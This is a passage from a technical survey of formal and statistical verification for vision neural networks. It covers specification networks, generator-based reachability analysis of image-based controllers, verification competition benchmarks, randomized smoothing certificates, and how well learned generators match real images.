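Xie and colleagues tested three requirements on MNIST digits and on the first ten classes of a German traffic-sign dataset. The networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons, and most of the images were reduced to 14 × 14 or 16 × 16 pixels. Five sets of networks and a range of values for ε and δ produced 2,200 tasks, each limited to 30 minutes on a laptop-class processor.

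| Requirement | Tasks per dataset | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a detector recognizes class c, the classifier answers c | 50 | Counterexamples, one timeout | All proved |
| If an autoencoder reproduces the input well, the classifier is confident | 1,000 | All counterexamples | All counterexamples |
| Two networks give the same outputs to within ε | 50 | All counterexamples | All counterexamples |

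The tool settled nearly every task, but only 50 of the 2,200 requirements were true. Xie and colleagues point out that they did not train the networks to satisfy them. The requirements are also very strict. The first and third apply to every possible image, so two separately trained networks have to agree even on random noise.

That makes the 50 proofs for traffic signs surprising. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains them. Another possible explanation is that the detectors, which had only 15 hidden neurons, rarely or never output "yes". If a detector never outputs "yes", every classifier satisfies the requirement. The paper doesn't report the detectors' accuracy, so we can't rule this out. A second query that searched for any input where the detector outputs "yes" would at least have revealed a detector that never does.

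Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples to the confidence requirement were mostly random noise, and Xie and colleagues couldn't find any that resembled a digit. They describe those found with the autoencoder as much more meaningful, but they show only two and don't measure the difference.

### When the specification network is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the controller brakes whenever the detector reports a stop sign. If the detector recognizes 97 of 100 photographed stop signs, the proof guarantees braking for those 97 but not for the other three. The guaranteed braking rate is therefore only as high as the detector's success rate.

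False alarms instead cause spurious counterexamples. If the detector mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the requirement is to brake for the balloon. A controller that correctly drives on violates this requirement, so the verifier reports a counterexample caused by the detector's mistake.

These effects depend on where the network appears in the requirement. For example, if the requirement is "if the controller accelerates, the detector reports a clear road", a detector that misses a pedestrian makes it too easy to satisfy, because the controller can accelerate towards the pedestrian without violating it.

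The worst case is an error that both networks share, because the proof succeeds and nothing reveals it. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks.

Verifying a controller against a detector makes sense if the detector needs more computing power than the car has, or if a regulator wants to test many manufacturers' controllers against the same reference. Otherwise, a detector good enough to define the requirement could arguably be installed in the car to trigger the brakes directly, without any proof. A larger detector also makes the verification query harder to solve, which limits the benefit in the first case.

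### Concepts from vision-language models

Training a separate detector for every concept takes a lot of work. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead gets the concepts from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that places pictures and phrases in the same vector space. The closer an image lies to a phrase such as "metallic", the more strongly it shows that concept. A requirement can then be, for example, that any image classified as a truck must be closer to "metallic" than to "ears".

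CLIP is far too large to include in a typical verification query. Mangal and colleagues avoid including it by learning a map from the classifier's internal features to CLIP's vector space. The verifier can then operate on the features instead of the image, much as it does with Hanspal and Lomuscio's encoding head. The result depends on both how accurate the map is and how well CLIP represents the concept.

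### An aircraft that has to stay on the runway

A controller's commands change what its camera records next, so a requirement on its behaviour has to cover many steps. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures from a camera on its wing. Each picture has only 8 × 16 grey pixels. From it the network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

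φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The aircraft must never leave the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, and it must move towards the centre. Neither requirement is stated in terms of pixels, so the network can misjudge the aircraft's position in some pictures and still satisfy both.

Katz and colleagues trained a GAN to map positions to images, using 10,000 flight-simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator takes p, θ and a two-number code for other differences, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Verifiers at the time worked best with plain ReLU networks, so they first trained a convolutional generator and then trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, to imitate it. When they trained the small network directly as a GAN, it produced only the gaps between the dashes.

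They joined the small generator to the controller. The combined network takes four inputs (p, θ and the two numbers of the code) instead of 128 pixels. They restricted each number of the code to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1, because the generator often produced unnatural details near the limits of the wider range.

The analysis has three stages:

1. **State cells.** Katz and colleagues divide the positions from −11 to 11 metres and the headings from −30 to 30 degrees into 128 intervals each. This gives 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
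2. **Steering bounds.** For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network can produce from any state in the cell and any allowed code. It uses branch and bound to a tolerance of 0.0001.
3. **Reachability.** The equations of motion turn each cell and its steering bounds into a box of possible next states. Every cell that overlaps the box counts as a possible successor.

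For a speed v, a wheelbase L and a time step Δt, the equations are

p ← p + vΔt sin θ,  θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and its wheels are 5 metres apart. One cell covers p from 4.98 to 5.16 metres and θ from 0 to 0.47 degrees. If the verifier bounds the steering angle between −5 and −3 degrees for this cell, then after a single one-second step, p is between 4.98 and 5.20 metres and θ is between −5.01 and −2.53 degrees. This box overlaps 12 cells, so the analysis has to allow for all 12.

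To find the safe starting states, the program marks every cell beyond the edge of the runway as unsafe. It then marks every cell that has a marked successor, and repeats this until no new cells are marked. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can't leave the runway. For a marked cell, the result is inconclusive, because the boxes include some states that the aircraft can't reach.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn.

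To check that the aircraft approaches the centre of the runway, the analysis worked forwards from all positions on the runway with headings within 10 degrees of straight ahead. The set of reachable cells shrank to a small region around the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds, which proves that the aircraft stays in that region from then on.

The analysis allows a different code at every step, so the image can change abruptly from one step to the next. Real images change more smoothly, so the guarantee is stronger than necessary in this respect. However, it applies only to images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator could match its training images, but those images came from a short stretch of one simulated runway. The researchers leave other weather and times of day to future work.

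### Composing the parts and unrolling the steps

The boxes in this analysis are larger than necessary. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) attributes this to two simplifications.

One simplification is that the steering bounds apply to the whole cell. In the example above, the hardest steering might occur only at the far edge of the cell, but the analysis combines it with every position and heading. Cai and colleagues call the resulting excess "one-step error". The other simplification is rounding each box up to whole cells, so the next step starts from every state in those cells, including states outside the box. They call this "multi-step error" because it builds up over time.

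To reduce one-step error, they composed the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into a single function from the current state to the next. They first added the equations as an extra network layer and ran α,β-CROWN on the result. This failed because the tangent goes to infinity at 90 degrees, and the verifier's initial rough bounds on the steering angle extended past that point. They then used nnenum, a verifier that can record exactly which inputs lead to which outputs, and replaced the equations of motion with linear approximations plus an error margin.

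To reduce multi-step error, the method unrolls the loop by connecting two or more copies of the whole system in a row, and it rounds to cells only at the end. It also computes the set of reachable states after each intermediate step, so it can't miss a moment when the aircraft is off the runway.

From one starting cell, the original method allowed 18 cells after one step and 55 after two. Composition reduced these to 13 and 40, and unrolling two steps reduced the 55 to 25. For the whole runway, the final region had 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition and 240 with two-step unrolling. The original region is 175% larger than the smallest one, which the paper's conclusion calls a reduction of 175%, but the reduction is 64%. In this rerun, the original method took 22 seconds of taxiing time to settle, compared with the 16 that Katz and colleagues reported.

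Cai and colleagues also verified an emergency braking system, which must stop a car before it reaches a stationary vehicle. They divided the possible combinations of distance, up to 60 metres, and speed, up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. The generated images have 24 times as many values as the runway images.

Rounding was a much bigger problem here. At 20 decisions per second, a car almost 60 metres away that moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second covers at most 1.5 centimetres per step, while a cell is 60 centimetres long. But if the car starts at the near edge of its cell, it can cross into the next one. After rounding, the analysis allows it to be anywhere in that cell, including at the next edge, so it can cross again one step later. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, the analysis allows a collision that would take at least 200 seconds.

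The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells Cai and colleagues proved safe when they unrolled different numbers of steps. Simulations had already found collisions from about a third of the cells.

| Controller | Unsafe in simulation | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 decisions per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
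| Transformer | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

Unrolling more than three steps made the combined network too large to verify in a practical time. Slowing the convolutional controller to 5 decisions per second let the car move further between roundings, and the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%. However, the number of cells with a collision in simulation rose by 4.4%, so a designer may have to accept a slightly worse controller to get one that is easier to certify.

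The braking results cover very little variation in appearance. The generator's code has four numbers, and Cai and colleagues let each vary by only 0.01 from zero, compared with 0.8 in the taxi study. They say wider ranges will need more scalable methods.

The taxi network has since become a competition benchmark called LinearizeNN. Its proposers approximate the joined generator and controller with linear functions, one for each region of states, and ask verifiers to prove that the approximation error stays within a stated margin. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools settled all 60 problems in 2026, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

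### Does the picture match the request?

Cai, Bak and a colleague also contributed the competition's image-generator benchmark, in which the generator itself is under test. The generator G reads a requested distance d and a code z of four numbers, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network D, the discriminator from the generator's training, reads the image and estimates the distance. The requirement is that the two distances match:

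|d − d₀| ≤ r and z in a small box  ⇒  |D(G(d, z)) − d₀| ≤ R

R is slightly larger than r. For example, if the requested distance is between 19.9 and 20.1 metres, the reading might have to be between 19.8 and 20.2 metres. D serves as a specification network because no formula gives the distance to a vehicle in an arbitrary image. The images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, and some of the networks include vision transformers.

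In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, five of the seven tools entered the benchmark. In 2026, ten tools appear in its results, which cover 21 problems:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Incorrect or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 0 |
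| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Proofs were much harder to get than counterexamples. Four tools found violations but proved nothing. SobolBox has the most entries in the "proved" column, but they aren't proofs, because it samples inputs and refines the most extreme ones. Kaulen and colleagues quote its developer, who calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

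At least 12 of the 21 requirements are false, so the two networks often disagree by more than the permitted margin. As with GenProve, a counterexample doesn't show which network is at fault. A proof establishes only that the two agree, and since they were trained together, they could agree even when the vehicle in the picture looks much closer than requested.

### Languages for richer requirements

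For years the competition's file format made such requirements hard to express, because VNN-LIB 1.0 couldn't describe several networks in one query or relate an output to an input. The LinearizeNN benchmark needed an extra connection that copied the inputs to the output layer so that the requirement could refer to both. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks and nonlinear conditions, and every benchmark in that year's main track had a version in the new format.

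Two of the benchmarks available only in the new format use aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. Judging by their names, "isomorphic" compares two networks and "monotonic" compares two runs of the same network. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 problems in each, proving 46 of the isomorphic problems and finding counterexamples to all 50 monotonic ones. Comparing two small networks, as Xie and colleagues did with a modified solver, no longer needs special software.

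VNN-LIB files are low-level lists of conditions. *Vehicle: Bridging the Embedding Gap in the Verification of Neuro-Symbolic Programs* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a language, Vehicle, that lets users write a requirement in the units of the problem, such as metres, even if the network takes rescaled numbers as input. Vehicle's compiler translates the requirement into queries for a verifier. The compiler can also produce a training objective that rewards the network for meeting the requirement, and a statement of the requirement for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

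Daggitt and colleagues verified that a simple car stays on a road despite a crosswind and an imperfect position sensor. The verifier proves a bound on every steering command the network can give. A proof in Agda then shows by induction that any controller within that bound keeps the car on the road indefinitely. This avoids dividing the states into cells, but someone has to find a bound that the network satisfies and that is strong enough for the induction. The task is easier than the taxi problem because the network reads position measurements, so the proof needs no model of what a camera would record.

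## Statistical certificates for learned and natural shifts

A verifier has to account for every layer of a network, so most proofs about joined networks have been limited to small ones. Randomized smoothing doesn't analyze the layers, so it works with a classifier of any size. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how far the input can move before the vote could change. The resulting guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

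### The vote and its radius

Let f be an ordinary classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f gives most often to x plus random noise, where the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label has at least a share p of the vote, and p is above one half, then g gives that label to every image within Euclidean distance

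R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the probability to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. This version of the formula assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes. If its share is known to be at most q, the radius is ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The proof uses the worst case, the classifier whose winning label loses votes fastest as x moves. This classifier has a flat boundary between two labels, at right angles to the movement. Moving x by a distance s reduces the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves the winner with 61% of the vote, and a move of 0.64 leaves it with half. For every other classifier with the same p, the winner keeps at least as many votes.

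Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit on p. If that limit is one half or less, the program abstains. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

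They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, enough to change one pixel value by half its range. Each certificate took 110 seconds. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, because an ordinary network usually handles such noise badly and so makes a poor smoothed classifier, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also points out.

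### A guarantee about the vote

The certificate applies to g, not f. The original network might misclassify x, and the certificate would still hold if enough noisy copies got the right label. The deployed system therefore has to use the vote to benefit from the certificate. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions by moving an image to just inside the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied.

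The error rate comes from the random draw of noise. Cohen and colleagues set it at 0.1% per image, so 10,000 runs could produce up to ten false certificates on average. A sound verifier has no such error rate. Smoothing also doesn't supply a counterexample when it fails to certify an image.

### Adding the noise to the code

Wong and Kolter used the same theorem with their CVAE. For a clean image x, they add noise to the code, decode it into a changed image, and classify that image. They repeat this over many draws and take the most common class. The theorem applies to any classifier, including a decoder followed by a network, and it guarantees that the most common class stays the same for every code within R of zero.

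They used 10,000 draws per image, which caps the radius at 3.2σ. They then chose each σ so that this cap fell on one of the radii they wanted to test. These are the results for the CIFAR-10 corruptions:

| Noise σ | Cap on radius | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 2.7 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
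| 1.22 | 3.9 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 10.2 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

An image can reach the cap only if all 10,000 decoded copies get the same label. A single copy with a different label was enough for an image to fail at 10.2, so the zero there is less serious than it looks. With 100,000 draws, the cap would have been 12.2, and an image could have reached 10.2 even if a few dozen copies had received a different label.

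Wong and Kolter suggest another reason is that the random codes lie far from the centre, at a distance of about 23. But that is roughly the typical distance for a code of 500 random numbers with σ = 1. With σ = 3.19 it would be about 71, well outside the perturbation set's full radius of 28. Most of the votes would then come from codes unlike any the decoder saw in training.

The 86.7% in the last row is also suspicious because it equals the clean accuracy. For both to be right, every correctly classified image would need at least 80% of the vote, even though more than half of them fell short of the 89% needed for radius 3.9. This is possible, but a copying error seems as likely. The 66.1% in the row above is a safer figure to quote for radius 2.7, a radius that mainly covers blurs and digital effects.

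For lighting, smoothing with σ = 6.90 certified the material label of 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35, which covers half of the encoded lighting changes. An adversarially trained model labeled 39.4% of pixels correctly under attack at that radius, but without a guarantee. The smoothed model was also less accurate on ordinary test photographs, at 30.7% compared with 41.7%.

Any of these certificates is difficult to use on an image that has already shifted, such as a foggy picture G(x, z) from a camera. The certified vote draws codes around z and decodes them with the clean image x, but the camera supplies neither. The program can only treat the foggy picture as clean and add more fog to it. The theorem covers that vote only if two changes in a row are equivalent to a single change whose code is the sum of their codes, and CVAE training does nothing to ensure this. A proof about the joined network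 avoids this problem because it covers the classifier's direct output on G(x, z).

### Smoothing over blur, brightness and rotation

For some hand-written changes, two applications combine into one. For example, blurring an image with a squared radius of 4 and then 9 gives the same result as blurring it once with 13. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) calls such changes resolvable and smooths directly over their parameters. The classifier blurs the incoming image by many random amounts and returns the most common prediction. If the image is already blurred, the extra blur adds to the existing blur, so the certificate applies to the picture the camera took.

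The best noise depends on the change. Blur can't be negative, so Li and colleagues draw its strength from an exponential distribution. If the mean is m, the certified radius is

R = m · ln(1 / (2(1 − p)))

For p = 0.9 and m = 1, the radius is 1.61. A bell curve with the same variance gives only 1.28.

Rotation isn't resolvable, because software blends neighbouring pixels each time it turns an image. Two turns of 15 degrees therefore don't give quite the same picture as one turn of 30. For rotation, Li and colleagues go back to adding noise to the pixels:

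1. They rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and certify a Euclidean ball around each result.
2. They bound how far the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest of these results, using a limit on how fast the pixels change with the angle.
3. If that distance is smaller than the radius of every ball, the balls cover the whole range of rotations.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 556 angles, with 200 finer increments between neighbouring angles to calculate the bound in step 2. Unlike DeepG's bounds, this bound does not have to pass through the classifier's layers.

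The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet photographs. An image counts as certified only if the prediction is also correct. The last column gives an ordinary network's accuracy under the same kind of attack.

| Change | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Brightness, up to 40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
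| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For blur and brightness, the certified share is almost as high as the accuracy under attack, so the bounds can hardly improve. For scaling, the ordinary network classifies more images correctly under attack than the smoothed one, because smoothing lowers accuracy so much even without an attack. A user would give up 13 points of measured accuracy for a guarantee.

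On CIFAR-10, TSS certified 70.6% of images for rotations up to 10 degrees and 63.6% for rotations up to 30 degrees. DeepG certified 62.5% and 10.6% for the same ranges. The DeepG paper reports a higher figure of 87.8% for rotations up to 10 degrees, presumably because it leaves out images that the network misclassifies before any rotation. An ImageNet certificate took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

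Changes such as zoom blur and pixelation aren't resolvable either. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a network to imitate the change, which makes their method the closest of these to a learned perturbation set. The network has the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x))

where θ is the severity and F₁, F₂ and H are themselves networks. Smoothing adds noise to the severity and also to the sum inside the brackets. The second kind of noise makes up for the fact that two changes in a row don't combine neatly. The price is a smaller radius, which the method divides by √(1 + D²), where D measures the worst mismatch between the two encodings as the severity changes. If D is 1, the radius shrinks by 29%. Someone has to find D by searching over severities, and a search that misses the worst case would overstate the radius.

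The certificate holds for the learned approximation of the shift. Hao and colleagues also prove a bound on the effect of the approximation's errors, which they consider small enough to ignore in practice.

### Safe images and accurate populations

If TSS certifies 70% of test images for brightness changes up to 40%, each certified image keeps its correct label under any such change. This guarantees accuracy of around 70% in changing light only if no image changes by more than 40%, and real conditions rarely have such a firm limit. On a foggy day, for example, most pictures may be nearly clear and a few almost white.

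Per-image certificates give a lower bound on accuracy across the whole shifted population if the average change is known. Suppose 80% of images are certified at radius 1 and the average change is 0.1. At most 10% of images can then change by 1 or more, so at least 70% stay correct. If the average change is 0.5, the guarantee drops to 30%.

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) prove a bound directly on a model's accuracy over the shifted population. They measure the shift by its Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance within pairs, over all one-to-one pairings of original images with shifted images that have the same label. If 90% of images stay the same and 10% move by 5, this distance is at most 0.5.

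The classifier applies one random change to each incoming image and labels the result, without a vote. If the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, then

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − ψ(ε)

For Gaussian noise, ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. The proof starts with a pair of similar images. Randomly perturbing each image produces two overlapping distributions, and the classifier's probabilities of being right on the two images can differ by at most the part that doesn't overlap. ψ is an upper bound on that part at a given distance between the images. Because ψ is concave, its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance.

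In the colour experiments, a parameter of 1 doubles the strength of one colour channel relative to the others. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate with noise of σ = 10, and a new camera doubles the red in every picture. Then ε is 1, ψ(ε) is 0.04, and accuracy stays at or above 81%. With σ = 1, accuracy could fall by up to 38 points. However, noise of σ = 10 typically makes one channel hundreds of times stronger than another, so the classifier has to work on images with very strange colours.

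Randomizing an image's colours can make certified accuracy independent of the size of the shift. Kumar and colleagues keep one randomly chosen colour channel, rescale it and blank out the other two. An image and its recoloured version then give exactly the same results, so the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1% for a colour shift of any size. Rotating every hue by a random angle similarly gives 87.9% for hue shifts. These guarantees are strong because the random change removes the information that the shift would have altered, but it's hard to see how to do this for snow.

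A certificate for the whole population took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples, about as many as ordinary smoothing needs for one image. But users can't tell from it which answers to trust. A model with a certified accuracy of 90% could still misread every stop sign if fewer than one image in ten contains one.

The user also has to supply ε. This is fairly easy with paired photographs, because the average distance between the two photographs in a pair is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, apart from sampling error. It is much harder without pairs. *Concave Certificates* (2026) notes that the distance to allow between a sample of N items and its population scales as N^(−1/n), where n is the number of dimensions. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each, that factor is 0.996, so collecting more images hardly helps. With the same number of samples, the factor would be 0.027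 for a change with three parameters.

A learned generator could in principle supply such a low-dimensional description. But Kumar and colleagues' method for image changes requires that a parameter of zero leave the image unchanged and that the parameters of successive changes add. The CVAE fails the first condition because its zero code produces a typical corruption. Kumar and colleagues use only fixed, hand-written distances and leave weather changes to future work.

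*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gets a population bound without random noise by combining a Wasserstein limit with a bound on how steeply the network's loss can change. Existing verifiers can calculate the steepness. However, Kumar and colleagues had already pointed out that bounds from this approach become extremely large for deep networks.

### Proof or statistics

| | Proof for a joined network | Smoothing over codes or parameters | Wasserstein certificate |
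|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The original classifier | A majority vote | A classifier with one random change per input |
| Claim | Every code in the set gives the right label | The vote is the same throughout the set | Accuracy stays above a bound |
| Chance of error | None if the software is correct | Usually 0.1% per image | 0.1% for the whole population |
| Cost in use | One run | Hundreds or thousands of runs | One run |
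| Needs from the generator | Layers that the verifier can bound | Only its outputs, but changes must combine | A distance with changes that add up |

Randomized smoothing used to be the clear choice for large networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues could say that no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet. The gap has narrowed, since α,β-CROWN can now prove that VGG-16 meets requirements, though for very small input changes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still calls smoothing the state of the art because it works with large networks of any design. It also treats the tens or hundreds of thousands of runs needed per certificate as an obstacle to using smoothing on generative models.

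For a small classifier that has to answer quickly, a proof is the better choice if a verifier can produce one, because it adds no computation when the classifier runs and the classifier doesn't need to be accurate on noisy inputs. For a large network, smoothing may be the only practical option, and a 0.1% chance of error probably matters little compared with doubts about the generator.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) smooths over a classifier's internal features and over named concepts, and finds that more noise can lower accuracy while raising the average certified radius. The average includes only images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining. As noise increases, fragile images can drop out, which raises the average even if the remaining images are no more robust. Wong and Kolter report the share of all test images certified at a fixed radius, which avoids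 this problem.

Smoothing has a clear advantage for learned shifts because it requires running the generator but not analyzing its internals. It can in principle handle a diffusion model, even one that adds fresh noise at every step, because the theorem also allows random functions. However, 10,000 samples with 50 steps each would take 500,000 runs of the diffusion network per certificate.

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model with far fewer samples. The model redraws a radar image of a vehicle from random viewpoints, and a vote over the classifier's predictions for these views decides the class. Under the strongest of the paper's standard pixel attacks, accuracy was 0% without a defence and 94.2% with ten views. This accuracy is measured, not certified, because the method randomises the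 viewpoint while the attacker changes the pixels of the generator's input, so the smoothing theorem gives no radius for the attack.

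## What the guarantee is worth when the generator is wrong

### What the proof covers

A certificate for a joined network is a theorem about one clean image x, one classifier C and one generator G with fixed weights. It guarantees that C gives the right label to every image G can produce from x within the latent radius. The theorem does not refer to real fog or real cameras, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator.

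Taken literally, the certificate also covers hardly any real photographs. If the generator's code has eight numbers, the certified images form a surface of at most eight dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. A real photograph has its own sensor noise and will almost never lie exactly on that surface. To apply the certificate to a photograph, we have to assume that the classifier gives the same answer on it as on the nearest generated image.

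Toledo and colleagues take a criterion from software verification, where engineers have long written models of a program's environment. The model must allow everything the real environment can produce, or a proof may not carry over to it. The model must also allow nothing else, or some counterexamples may be infeasible. A learned generator usually fails both requirements, because it misses some real images and generates others that never occur.

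### How far away a real image is

Wong and Kolter report an approximation error of 0.005 for their CIFAR-10 corruptions. A note in their appendix explains that they average squared errors over all the values in an image. The total squared error is therefore 0.005 × 3,072 = 15.4, and the Euclidean distance from a real corrupted image to the nearest member found is typically

√15.4 ≈ 3.9

This calculation assumes pixel values from 0 to 1, which fits the reported errors. The result matches the latent radius of 3.9 in the same paper only by coincidence. The same calculation for the lighting photographs, which have about 70,000 values each, gives a distance of about 20.

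A distance of 3.9 is large by the standards of norm-ball certificates. Cohen and colleagues certified about half of their ImageNet photographs at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, and those images are much bigger. In the maximum norm, a mean squared error of 0.005 means that at least one value is off by 0.07 or more. Wu and colleagues tested their refinement loop on norm-ball benchmarks with radii of only 0.012 to 0.015.

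The figure of 3.9 is probably too high, because the search for the nearest member was imperfect. Codes drawn at random from the encoder's bell curve had an average error of 0.000573, which corresponds to a distance of 1.3, and most of those codes probably lie inside the full latent radius of 28. But even 1.3 is more than twice the radius of 0.5.

For fog, both figures are too optimistic at the radii where certification succeeded, because they describe the set at radius 28. Wong and Kolter's certificates reached only 3.9, and even a radius of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow, so the certified image nearest to a foggy photograph may not look foggy.

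The CVAE theorems don't close this gap, since they only bound the distance to the nearest member.

### Adding a norm ball around each generated image

An obvious repair is to inflate the set, so that it includes every image within some distance r of a generated one:

‖z‖ ≤ δ and ‖e‖ ≤ r  ⇒  C(G(x, z) + e) = y

The certificate covers a real image if r is at least the distance from that image to the learned set. An average distance isn't enough to establish this, because many images lie further away than the average.

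The repair loses much of the benefit of using a generator. The vector e has one number for each pixel value, so a joined network with 8 inputs grows to 3,080, which makes splitting the input ranges impractical. The set again contains static that no camera produces. The requirement is also harder to meet than ordinary norm-ball robustness, because the classifier has to withstand static around every generated image instead of around one photograph. With r = 3.9, an attacker could flip 15 colour values from one extreme to the other in addition to applying the worst fog.

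A version that takes less computation uses the margin. Suppose the verifier proves that the correct label leads by at least m on every generated image, and that the lead can shrink by at most L for each unit of distance. The label then holds within m/L of any generated image. If m = 2 and L = 1, that distance is 2, but if L = 10, it is 0.2. Provable values of L for deep networks tend to be very large, so this approach rarely gives a useful distance.

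Published experiments have barely tested inflated sets. The VeriFlow proof covered only neighbours within 0.001 of each generated image of a zero, about a seventieth of the 0.07 above. Katz and colleagues left combining generated variation with pixel noise to future work.

### Images that never occur

Unrealistic images from the generator don't normally weaken a successful proof, but images that no longer show the labelled object do. If the generator turns some 3s into 8s, a classifier must label those 8s "3" to be certified. Training against the learned perturbation set would teach the classifier the same mistake.

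Wong and Kolter chose their latent radius to include every held-out corruption. They note that this radius also includes changes unlike any in the data, some of them unwanted. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute this problem to the latent code, whose values have no physical meaning. Nobody knows where to limit those values, so researchers set wide limits, and the generator produces many images the camera would never take.

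Their generator takes no latent code, so it maps each position of a car or a cart to a single picture. Training penalizes errors most heavily in the parts of the picture that affect the controller. To find those parts, the program covers one patch of a real image at a time and measures how much the controller's action changes. A second penalty applies when the controller acts differently on the real picture and the generated one. On a simulated braking system and three simple control tasks, the resulting bounds on the safety margin were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than those obtained with a GAN.

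Using only one picture for each position narrows the bounds, but the proof then covers no variation in light or weather. The method removes false images but also leaves out more real ones, so it suits a fixed camera in constant light better than a car driving in winter.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but gives each number in the latent code a physical meaning, such as the strength of the light. This is possible because a simulator records the lighting of every training image. The certified set then consists of the images the model generates for every light level in a stated range. An engineer can understand and question that range, unlike a latent radius of 0.157, which has no physical meaning.

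### Measuring what the generator misses

The most direct check is the approximation error on pairs that the generator has not seen. Katz and colleagues developed a related measure for their taxiing aircraft, which they call recall. For each simulator image, they look for the code whose generated picture is closest to it:

minimize ‖G(z, s) − o‖ over all allowed codes z

Here o is the image and s is the position and heading at which the simulator produced it. The minimization uses a verifier's branch-and-bound search instead of gradient descent, so the result is within a small tolerance of the true minimum. Recall at distance r is the share of images that have a generated picture within distance r.

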